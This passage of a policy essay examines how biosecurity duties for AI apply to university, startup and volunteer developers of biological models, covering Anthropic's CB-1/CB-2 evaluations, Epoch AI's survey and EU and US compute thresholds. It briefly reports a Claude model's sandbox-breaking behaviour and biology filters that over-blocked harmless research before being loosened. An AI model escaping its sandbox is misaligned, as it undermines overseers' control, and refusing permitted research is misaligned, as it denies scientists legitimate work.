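# Applying hazard-category duties to academic and open-source developers of biological AI

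## Hazard-category duties and the people who build biological AI

Governments and AI companies sort the dangerous things an AI model might do into hazard categories, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. If a model falls into one of these categories, its developer must test it, add safeguards, restrict who can use it or report to an authority. Most of the people who drafted these category-linked duties had in mind frontier developers, the few well-funded firms (including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

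A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein sequences, genomes and the shapes of molecules, and predicts or designs sequences, structures or functions. Researchers use these models to look for drugs, improve enzymes and design vaccines. Some models also have misuse-relevant capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a pathogen more dangerous. Most publicly documented biological models come from universities. A duty drafted for a large company may therefore apply to a professor and two doctoral students, and it is unclear whether they could carry it out.

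A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer can keep them on its own servers and answer queries through a hosted interface (an API), or it can post them for download, a practice known as open weights. Once the weights are posted, the developer can't see what people do with the model or recall it. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its abilities or add new ones. This costs much less than training a model from scratch. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is a proxy for a model's scale and cost, and some legislators use it to decide which models a law covers.

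### One firm's practice, step by step

Under a category-linked duty, someone first defines the category. The developer then tests the model against that definition, and someone judges whether the results cross a threshold. If they do, the developer adds safeguards, limits access, and monitors use after release. A loose definition undermines every later step, because nobody can design a test for "dangerous in biology" or say what score would pass.

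Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers nearly the whole sequence for one release. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model and its reasons for releasing it. Fable, which is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is limited to vetted users, have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Anthropic defines two levels of model capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could rely on it, at every stage from design to deployment, in place of the world-class specialist they would otherwise have to recruit.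 Both levels depend on what a certain kind of user could do with the model but not without it, so a biology exam score cannot establish whether a model has reached either one. Anthropic writes these definitions and can change them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons.

Human testers are needed to apply definitions like these. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked mostly with an early version of the model that lacked its trained refusals. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside tester, also ran a 16-hour exercise on protecting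 a crop against an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using language models. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

Anthropic also ran automated tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped to build, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged about 0.22. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished data for two more tasks. The first was on designing RNA sequences. Dyno had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Anthropic concluded that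 the model matched the best of them. The second was to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and Anthropic compared the model with ESM-2, a protein model that anyone can download.

None of these scores was decisive. Anthropic wrote that it could not be fully confident whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, and treated it as having crossed it as a precaution. It judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, because the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still kept the wider biology restrictions it had put on the previous Mythos model. In an outside review of the CB-2 decision, MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

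The next release, in November, raised the same difficulty. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have triggered it. That complaint seems right, because Anthropic publishes marks for single tests but none for the threshold as a whole. The final step is therefore a judgement by people who have seen a great deal of evidence, and another laboratory could not copy that step from the document.

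For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic runs automated filters (classifiers) on exchanges in real time, controls who is exempt from them, pays outsiders who report weaknesses, stays ready to respond quickly when someone gets past the safeguards, and protects the weights against theft. Biologists who need more than Fable allows can apply to a verification programme for access to Mythos. Anthropic keeps this arrangement for the models announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the general version still blocks most biology research tasks and hands blocked requests to another Claude model.

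The filters need constant adjustment. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them stopped harmless work, but still barred virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reported a further drop of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

Monitoring is the last step. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. But even a firm with Anthropic's advantages has lapses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described 11 months in which the filters did not cover the firm's contractors.

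### What the sequence needs from a developer

Few of these duties work without a company to carry them out. Anthropic promises regular risk reports covering all its models, and it names Anthropic Ireland as their provider in the European Economic Area. So a regulator knows whom to contact, and can expect an answer next year about a model released this year. A duty to monitor or report has little effect if the developer has since dissolved.

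The developer also needs staff who can test, or the contacts to bring in people who can. Computing time is easier to get. In the virus-shell task, each attempt had one graphics processor for at most 24 hours, and there were eight attempts in each of five set-ups. That is at most 40 processor-days, which many university clusters could spare. A panel of chemical and biological defence specialists or an unpublished dataset is harder to get.

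Anthropic also keeps control over deployment because the weights stay on servers it controls. It can offer two versions of one model, vet the users of one of them, loosen a filter in August and again in November, and cut off an account. If it had posted the weights for download on 1 September, it would have lost all these options that day.

A developer may control a model and still be unable to add some safeguards. Claude takes requests in ordinary language, so a filter can look for signs of the user's intent. A protein model may take a string of letters that stand for amino acids and return another string. A vaccine designer and someone with worse intentions could enter the same letters, and a filter would have only the sequence to examine. Some of Anthropic's methods therefore do not carry over to a biological model, even one behind an API.

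Safeguards such as filters cost money, and the customers whose requests pass through Anthropic's filters help to pay for them. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens for the November models. A developer who releases a model as a free download earns nothing from the download to pay for upkeep.

### Who builds biological models

The most useful count of how many developers of biological AI have these things comes from a survey of 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, produced the survey, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned it. David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote it, and Epoch AI's *Publications* lists it under 20 February 2026.

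They searched three databases of scientific papers and got roughly 34,000 candidates. A language model screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and discarded papers that did not introduce a relevant model. Another language model extracted details of each remaining model, such as its training data, how its developers released it, and any safeguards. People reviewed the 72 entries that Epoch calls "notable" and checked every entry with a reported safeguard. Apart from those safeguard checks, the other 1,124 entries rely on AI extraction alone.

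The manual check catches safeguards that the extraction recorded but that do not exist. It cannot find ones that the extraction missed. The extraction prompt required an explicit statement in the paper for each form of release, so weights that a group posted later and did not mention in the paper would not count. Epoch has data on the developers' organisations for only about 72% of the models. It also has little data on what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use, and companies' share of the whole field may well be larger than their share of the published part of it.

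With those reservations, universities account for the vast majority of published models, followed by research institutes and then corporations. Most models come from the United States or China. Of the 865 models with known organisations, 249 (29%) involved organisations from more than one country, which complicates the question of whose law applies even before any testing. Models for protein engineering and for designing small molecules (mostly for drugs) make up nearly half of the database. Models that predict pathogen properties, where misuse is easiest to imagine, are a smaller group.

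About one in five models (253) is a fine-tune of an existing model. ESM-2, the point of comparison in Anthropic's test, is the base for 58 of them, followed by ProtBERT with 15 and AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2 with seven each. The developers of these fine-tunes did not train the base model and may know little about it beyond what its makers published.

Developers release the code needed to run 58% of models, the training data for 46%, the training code for 28% and the weights for 23%; these groups overlap. Only 3.8% of models are available solely through an API, the arrangement closest to Anthropic's. The share with released weights is lower than talk of "open" biological AI might suggest, but a competent outsider who has the training code and data can retrain a model without its weights.

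Training a biological model can be cheap. Epoch has estimates of training compute for only a small subset of these models, ranging from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. One graphics processor can do the lower amount in a day or less. The upper amount costs millions of dollars but is still about a hundredth of the compute in a frontier training run. Epoch doubts that compute is the main constraint on biological models. It points instead to the supply and quality of data, and thinks compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

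Very few developers reported any of the steps in the sequence. Epoch counted a risk assessment if the developers had completed a formal process before release, such as threat modelling or consultation with biosecurity experts. It counted an evaluation if they had tested whether the model could do something risky. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks did not count as either. The survey includes frontier language models, nearly all of which have such measures, so the overall shares overstate how common the measures are in the rest of the field. The model counts in this table are approximations calculated from Epoch's percentages.

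| Measure | Share of all 1,196 models | Number of models | Number without frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 30 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 2.3% | 28 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 17 |

Of the 17 biological models with a safeguard, perhaps one filters requests or outputs during use. Most of the others rely on changes made after training or, like Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, on training data without certain viral sequences. Epoch did not assess whether any of these safeguards work. In an earlier Epoch dataset from 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3% of about 360 models. They chose those models differently, favoring recent and prominent ones, so the two figures do not establish a trend, but neither is evidence that safeguards are common.

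Corporations are far more prominent among the 72 notable models than in the full database, which complicates the picture of an academic field. One could conclude that the danger comes from companies, which can bear the duties, and that regulators can leave academics alone. The virus-shell test lends this view some support. Mythos 5.1, working without a protein model, predicted better than a plain application of ESM-2, so a frontier company's general-purpose model can already outperform a widely used biological model on at least one biological task.

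But Epoch counts a model as "notable" if it has a well-known creator, more than 100 citations, or more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, if it was published in *Nature* or *Science*, or at Epoch's own discretion. These criteria measure attention, and an obscure model can still be hazardous. The 72 also include the frontier language models, probably about 20 of them, which raises the companies' share without showing who builds the leading protein or genome models. If data matters more than compute, a small academic model trained on the right sequences could be more capable of harm than its size suggests. Thirty-eight models in the survey used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Neither count shows how hazard is distributed, and the larger one probably overstates academics' share of it while the smaller one probably understates it.

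### Three developers

Three invented developers will serve to try out each part of a duty.

The first is a university group made up of a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students. They fine-tune a public protein model to predict how mutations change a virus's surface protein, which is useful for vaccine design, and publish the paper, code and weights. A year later, the student who did the training has a job elsewhere and the grant has run out. The second is a startup with a dozen employees that trained its own protein-design model and sells API access to it, mostly to drug companies. The third is a volunteer project. Its contributors live in several countries, and some use pseudonyms. They rebuild a published model with donated computing time and post the weights. They have no company, foundation or contract with one another.

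| What the duty needs | University group | Startup | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting legal entity | The university lasts, the group does not | Yes, until it fails or a buyer takes over | None |
| Staff who can test | Biologists, but nobody trained to test for misuse | One or two people, with other jobs to do | Whoever has a free evening |
| Control over deployment | None after publication | Yes, while the model stays behind the API | None after publication |
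| Ability to add safeguards | Only before release | Yes, within the limits of sequence data | Only before release, if contributors agree |
| Money | A research grant that ends | Some revenue, little to spare | Donated computing time |

The university group is unusual because its first row looks better than it is. A university has lawyers and safety committees, and it will probably still exist in fifty years. But it may not know that the model exists, and the only person who could say what went into the training data no longer works there. A regulator's letter would therefore reach the right institution but might go unanswered.

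The startup comes closest to Anthropic's position and mainly lacks staff and money, which someone else could in principle supply. But monitoring requires reading customers' queries, and a drug company may refuse a contract that allows this because its unpublished sequences are trade secrets. A large firm can afford to lose a customer over this more easily than a company with only eight.

The volunteer project fails on every row of the table. Its members may well include better biologists than the startup employs, but no one can require them to run a test or to still be contributing next month. To impose a duty, an authority would have to pursue individual contributors, some of whom it could not identify, or turn to the website that hosts the files.

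All three can also be involved in the same model. Suppose the volunteers fine-tune the weights that the university group published, and the startup, which can't afford to train its own model, sells access to the result. The university group can no longer change the model that the others built on. The volunteers may have added the ability that makes the model hazardous, and nobody can summon them. The startup can filter and monitor use, but it didn't train the model and may not know what data the others used.

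## Which biological AI models current AI laws cover

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York sort models by training compute, by what a model produces, or by its developer's revenue, and were not designed around biology. Under these laws, none of the three invented developers has a clear duty to test its model for misuse or to restrict who uses it. All three fall far outside the American laws. Whether EU law covers them is less certain, and much of the dispute is about whether a string of amino acids counts as language.

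### The European test

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must document the model for the authorities and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

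Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. The basic duties for general-purpose models don't address weapons, so a university lab that owed only those would have to write about copyright and training data but would not have to test for misuse. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the EU postponed those rules in July 2026. A law-firm note on Mondaq lists the high-risk uses, which include biometrics, education, employment and border management but not protein design.

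The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Nobody can measure either quality directly, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, offered a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under paragraph 17, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Paragraph 20 excludes models that meet this test but can do only a narrow set of tasks, and includes models that fail it but "exceptionally" display significant generality.

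These guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own interpretation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a startup with a dozen employees, the relevant limit is €15 million.

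The Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July 2025 and describe duties that began on 2 August 2025 as imminent. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, which would suggest a recent revision, but this is probably a mistake for 2025.

Before publication, the Commission raised the threshold from the 10²² FLOP proposed in its consultation draft to 10²³ FLOP, according to a comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A footnote in the final guidelines explains that several of the draft's example models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but that academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission thought these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, so it set the threshold partly to exclude academic developers.

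A developer can check whether its model exceeds the threshold by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. In a biological model, a token is usually an amino acid or a DNA letter. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Its training therefore took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the threshold.

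*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed legal study of a biological model, probably misstates the training compute of one model. It examines a family of protein models from the startup EvolutionaryScale and reports that even the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The same arithmetic, applied to the paper's own count of 771 billion tokens, gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, some fifteen times below the threshold. The reported figure probably belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters.

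The correction weakens the case for covering the smallest version, the one they most wanted covered. Anyone can download that version, and they chose to study it because a bad actor could most easily copy it. EvolutionaryScale keeps the two larger versions behind an API with safety filters. If the arithmetic is right, the only version that certainly exceeds the compute threshold is one that its developer still controls.

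### Whether proteins are a language

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), Melissa Hopkins, a lawyer at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the best-known case that the Commission has left a gap. The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act, lists biological attacks among the systemic risks. But Hopkins argued that the language requirement seems to exclude the models that could do most to make an attack deadlier. A chatbot might help more people attempt an attack, while a biological model might help someone design a worse pathogen. Developers of biological models could read paragraph 17 and reasonably conclude that they have no duties under the Act.

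Hopkins offered the Commission two ways to close the gap without changing the law. First, it could declare that protein and DNA sequences are a language. Paragraph 17 uses the phrase "generate language" without specifying human language, and ESM3-large processes and generates sequences in which different combinations of amino acids carry different meanings. Alternatively, the Commission could use the exception in paragraph 20. ESM3-large stores biological knowledge and reasons across a protein's sequence, structure and function, which Hopkins compared with the abilities that led the Commission to choose language as a test.

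Her proposal to treat proteins as a language is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. In paragraph 19, the European Commission explained that models trained on text or speech can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." Its footnotes extend "text" only to computer code and "audio" only to speech. Its examples of models outside the Act include one that plays chess and one that models weather or physical systems, each with ten times the required compute. Chess moves are also strings of symbols with strict rules, so if proteins are a language, it is difficult to explain why chess notation is not.

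The Act's history supports the same conclusion. The original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that campaigners had spotted the gap before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the chatbot made it politically impossible to ignore. The negotiators who added the rules were thinking mostly about conversational models.

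Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, although they would like the model to be covered. Users can prompt ESM3 with keywords for a protein's function, but it returns a sequence or a set of atomic coordinates. The conclusion deserves some weight because it runs against what the researchers wanted.

Paragraph 20 is the better route because it depends on the Act's own definition and not on a metaphor. Under recital 98, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the training data). Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. It can also generate new proteins, predict their structure, find a sequence to fit a given structure, label functions and refine a design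 over several rounds.

The Act doesn't say whether those five are distinct tasks or five aspects of one task. The Commission's examples suggest a strict reading, since the Commission also excludes a model that composes songs with lyrics, on the ground that writing music is a narrow set of tasks. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that the Commission did not mean to admit a whole field of science.

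Hopkins also argued that even a narrow model might qualify, because biological models work well in chains, where one model's output becomes the next one's input. This is her weakest point, because the definition applies to each model separately and nearly any program can pass its output to another.

Regulators are currently more likely to apply the narrow reading, while a court that started from the Act itself could adopt either reading. The law firm CMS backed Hopkins's call for clearer guidance in *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap*. In August 2026, the Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026) announced a study of 480 biological models by the Commission's own scientists, but the announcement should not be read as a legal opinion.

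### Systemic risk below the compute threshold

If the Commission accepted ESM3-large as a general-purpose model, EvolutionaryScale would owe documentation and a copyright policy. To require misuse testing, the Commission would also have to find systemic risk, which it presumes only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. ESM3-large was trained with about a tenth of that.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this. One of them, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the type of a model's inputs and outputs, with "biological sequences" as the example. Qureshi and colleagues inferred from this that legislators had biological risk in mind. The legislators very likely did, but a model that handles both ordinary text and DNA would also fit the criterion,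 so the example does not prove that they meant to include models that handle only DNA.

Another phrase in the same criterion, about setting the state of the art "for each modality", helps their case more. On that basis, a protein model would have to be among the best at proteins, but would not have to match a frontier chatbot at everything.

Someone would still have to show that the model is dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judged that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They acknowledged that these ratings are subjective and that no experiment supports them. They also cited other researchers who doubt that current biological models add much real-world risk. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and these ratings would be weak evidence for keeping it.

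They proposed four remedies, which would affect small developers quite differently. The Commission could designate ESM3 by name. That would at least give one developer clear notice, but it would not address the hundreds of models the Commission has not examined. The Commission could also drop or loosen the language requirement on its own and fairly quickly. Developers would then have to document every sufficiently general biological model above 10²³ FLOP, including harmless ones, while smaller hazardous models would remain uncovered.

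The legislators could instead amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a hazardous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This is slow, but it is the only one of the four remedies that addresses the Act's underlying fault, which is that a model must be general-purpose before its danger can be considered. The last remedy is to use other laws, such as the proposed Biotech Act or the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list biological models. Export controls would not help with a bad actor already inside the EU.

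Designation would also not specify how a lab should test. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. A firm with a testing department may welcome that discretion, but a professor who has never run such a test would have no example to follow.

### Exemptions for research and open release

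The research exemption gives the university group a stronger defence than any argument about language. Under Article 2(6), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that a model loses the exemption if either its development or its deployment has another purpose.

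It is less clear whether the exemption still applies once the group posts the weights. The professor's purpose was research, but a drug company may then download the model and use it commercially. One could argue that the developer's purpose decides the matter, or that a release open to everyone was never solely for research. Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is of limited help. It keeps other AI systems within the Act even if people may use them for research. The startup therefore isn't exempt just because its customers are scientists, and Hopkins placed ESM3-large outside the exemption for a similar reason.

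The group can also argue that its releases are not commercial, as when a professor posts weights alongside a paper. In the legal sense, a provider makes a model available only "in the course of a commercial activity", though the model may be free. But the European Commission also gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and it does not explain when an unpaid upload counts as commercial. This may be the main argument for the volunteers, who can't claim a research purpose as easily.

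The volunteers' case also raises the question of who the provider would be. A provider can be a natural person. When individuals develop a model for a collaborative, the Commission decides case by case, but the provider is usually the coordinator or the collaborative itself. The website that hosts the files is not the provider. The volunteer who organises the work and posts the weights could therefore, in principle, be personally liable for the whole group's model. Although this rule is clear, it would be almost useless if that volunteer used a pseudonym.

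There is also a much smaller exemption for open release. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

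The open-source exemption requires a properly open licence, and the Commission lists research-only terms among the restrictions that disqualify a licence. A lab that limits its model to research use therefore loses this exemption, but strengthens its claim that the model exists solely for research. This benefits most labs, since the research exemption removes every duty. A lab is worse off only if a court later rejects the research claim, because it then has more duties than if it had let everyone use the model freely. The Commission does accept some safety conditions in an open licence, such as verifying users for safety reasons or banning specific dangerous uses, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate.

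This exemption does not cover the startup, because it charges for access and does not release its weights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. In the Commission's view, internal use counts when it is essential to a product or service for others. A drug company's private protein model could meet that condition, but it would also have to be general-purpose.

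Any provider that is covered and placed its model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Developers who fine-tune

The university group fine-tuned an existing model, as many biological developers do. The Commission decided that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk.

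A third of Evo 2's training compute is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A modern graphics processor performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need nearly sixty years to do that much computation. University labs do not fine-tune on that scale. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications of any kind may currently meet the criterion and described it as "primarily forward-looking".

The one-third figure is based on the reasoning that a big change needs a lot of new data, and training on a lot of data needs compute. This may be sound for a general chatbot, but a biological developer can add a few thousand carefully chosen virus sequences using a tiny fraction of the original compute, and hazard may depend on exactly those sequences. In theory the Commission could still act on such a modification, since the compute figure is only an indication and the underlying criterion is a significant change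 in systemic risk. In practice, a postdoctoral researcher who follows the guidance will only compare the compute used for the modification with the one-third threshold.

A fine-tuner covered by the rule has limited basic duties, because the documentation need only describe the modification and the new data. But the rule does not cover most biological fine-tunes, since it applies only if the original model is general-purpose. On the narrow reading, a protein model such as ESM-2 is not general-purpose, so the university group could use any amount of compute to fine-tune it without becoming a provider.

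If the startup sells access to the volunteers' fine-tune of the university's model, none of the three has a duty to test for biological misuse. The volunteers used too little compute in making the hazardous change to count as providers, and the Act may not have covered the original model either. The startup may have other duties because it sells an AI product, but it does not inherit a testing duty from the university or the volunteers, since neither had one.

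### American thresholds

The United States once had a rule specifically for biological models. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, companies had to report to the federal government on their most powerful models, including how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The general threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ FLOP, but it was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

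This was the clearest attempt so far to put a hazard category into a compute rule, but it required only reports, not safeguards. It was addressed to companies, so a professor could have argued that it didn't apply. The startup would have had to report if its model was large enough. The university group and the volunteers would almost certainly have been far below the compute threshold anyway.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a paper from a hackathon in April 2026, compared 14 American policy instruments with the risks of protein-engineering models and found no equivalent replacement for it on biosecurity. The paper was a weekend project, not a full legal survey, but specialists had already asked Congress to fill the gap it describes. In April 2025 the Center for Health Security (2025) proposed a narrow law with evaluation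 standards for biological AI, wider federal oversight of dual-use research, and a procedure for deciding which biological datasets need managed access.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. No published biological model has come near that threshold. A frontier model must also be trained on a broad dataset and designed for general output, so a protein model might not qualify at any size. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

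New York's RAISE Act originally used a different financial test, based on the cost of computing, but its sponsors later aligned it with California's thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. At 10²⁶ FLOP, that exclusion makes little practical difference. Any other state law that sorts models by compute, including Illinois's SB 315, would need a threshold about 45 times lower than California's to cover even Evo 2.

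### Four models against the triggers

The comparison also includes RFdiffusion, a University of Washington model that designs new protein structures. It includes AlphaFold 3 as well, which comes from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs and predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. The compute figures are estimates, and the row on generality is a judgement.

| Trigger | RFdiffusion | AlphaFold 3 | ESM3-large | Evo 2 |
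|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | 1.38 × 10²³ | about 10²⁴ | about 2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU: over 10²³ FLOP | No | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Yes |
| EU: generates language | No | No | Only if proteins count | Only if DNA counts |
| EU: general despite failing the test | Unlikely | Unlikely | Arguable | Arguable |
| EU: research exemption | Strong claim | Weak claim | Weak claim | Plausible claim |
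| EU: open-source exemption, if covered | Yes | No, non-commercial terms | No, weights not public | Yes |
| EU: systemic risk presumed (over 10²⁵) | No | No | No | No |
| EU: systemic risk by designation | Only if general-purpose | Only if general-purpose | Only if general-purpose | Only if general-purpose |
| Rescinded US order: over 10²³, mainly biological sequences | No | Arguable, much of its data is structures | Yes | Yes, if its makers count as companies |
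| California and New York: over 10²⁶ | No | No | No | No |
| Revenue over $500 million | Yes, if the whole university counts | Yes | Unlikely | Arc no, its partner Nvidia yes |

AlphaFold 3 is so close to the European training-compute threshold of 10²³ that two honest engineers could disagree about which side it falls on. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so an estimate of 1.38 × 10²³ is compatible with a true figure just under 10²³.

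A revenue threshold may not protect academics, because a large research university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. If a legislator lowered the compute threshold to reach biological models but left the revenue test alone, a small startup or a group of volunteers would still escape the heavier duties, but a professor with two doctoral students might not, unless the law had a university exemption like the one in New York's 2025 bill.

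### What compute and revenue can measure

ESM3-large took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as RFdiffusion, and scientists use both to design proteins. You can't tell from a model's training compute what it learned about viruses, or whether it could help someone make a virus more dangerous. If Epoch AI is right that data matters more than compute in biology, compute is an even poorer guide to these risks.

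For general-purpose language models, compute has been a more reasonable guide. Their developers have mostly scaled up the same approach, and a model that gets better at most things tends to get better at biology as well. Biological models have different designs, data and purposes, so compute is a poor basis for comparing them.

Lowering the compute threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP would include RFdiffusion, but Epoch's compute estimates for biological models start at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a threshold that low would also cover models that design enzymes for detergent or screen small molecules for drugs. Many of their developers would be academics who had never thought about biosecurity and had no particular reason to.

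A good argument for compute thresholds is that anyone can check them. The European Commission lets developers estimate compute from the number of processors and the hours they ran, or from the size of the model and its data. A developer can do this before training starts, without a biologist or a dangerous experiment. When Anthropic assessed hazard directly, it needed a panel of weapons specialists and still had to make a judgement call. The Commission admitted that compute is an "imperfect proxy", and said it chose the measure partly to limit the burden on the many developers who have to work out whether the Act applies to them. A doctoral student can quickly establish that a small model is under 10²³ FLOP, but might need a lawyer to interpret a vaguer rule about dangerous capabilities, or might decide not to publish.

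The use of revenue thresholds can be defended in a similar way. Legislators use them to find developers that can afford to comply with a duty, which works reasonably well for companies, but they were never meant to identify hazardous models.

The reply justifies sparing small developers from duties designed for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that their models are safe to ignore. Current laws treat the two as the same thing. A developer below the thresholds has no biosecurity duties, not even to provide a short written statement of whether the training data included human viruses. The university group could write one in an afternoon while the student who trained the model is still there. A law could require this statement based on what a biological model can do, whatever its size, but somebody would have to decide which capabilities trigger the requirement.

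## Sorting biological models by what they can do

Under a capability-based category, a regulator would list abilities of concern, and any developer whose model had one of them would owe a duty, whatever the model's size or the developer's revenue. A small model would no longer exempt the university group, and the developer of a large model that designs detergent enzymes would owe no duty. However, someone with some knowledge of biological weapons would have to judge whether each model would help anyone make one.

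### The Global Risk Index

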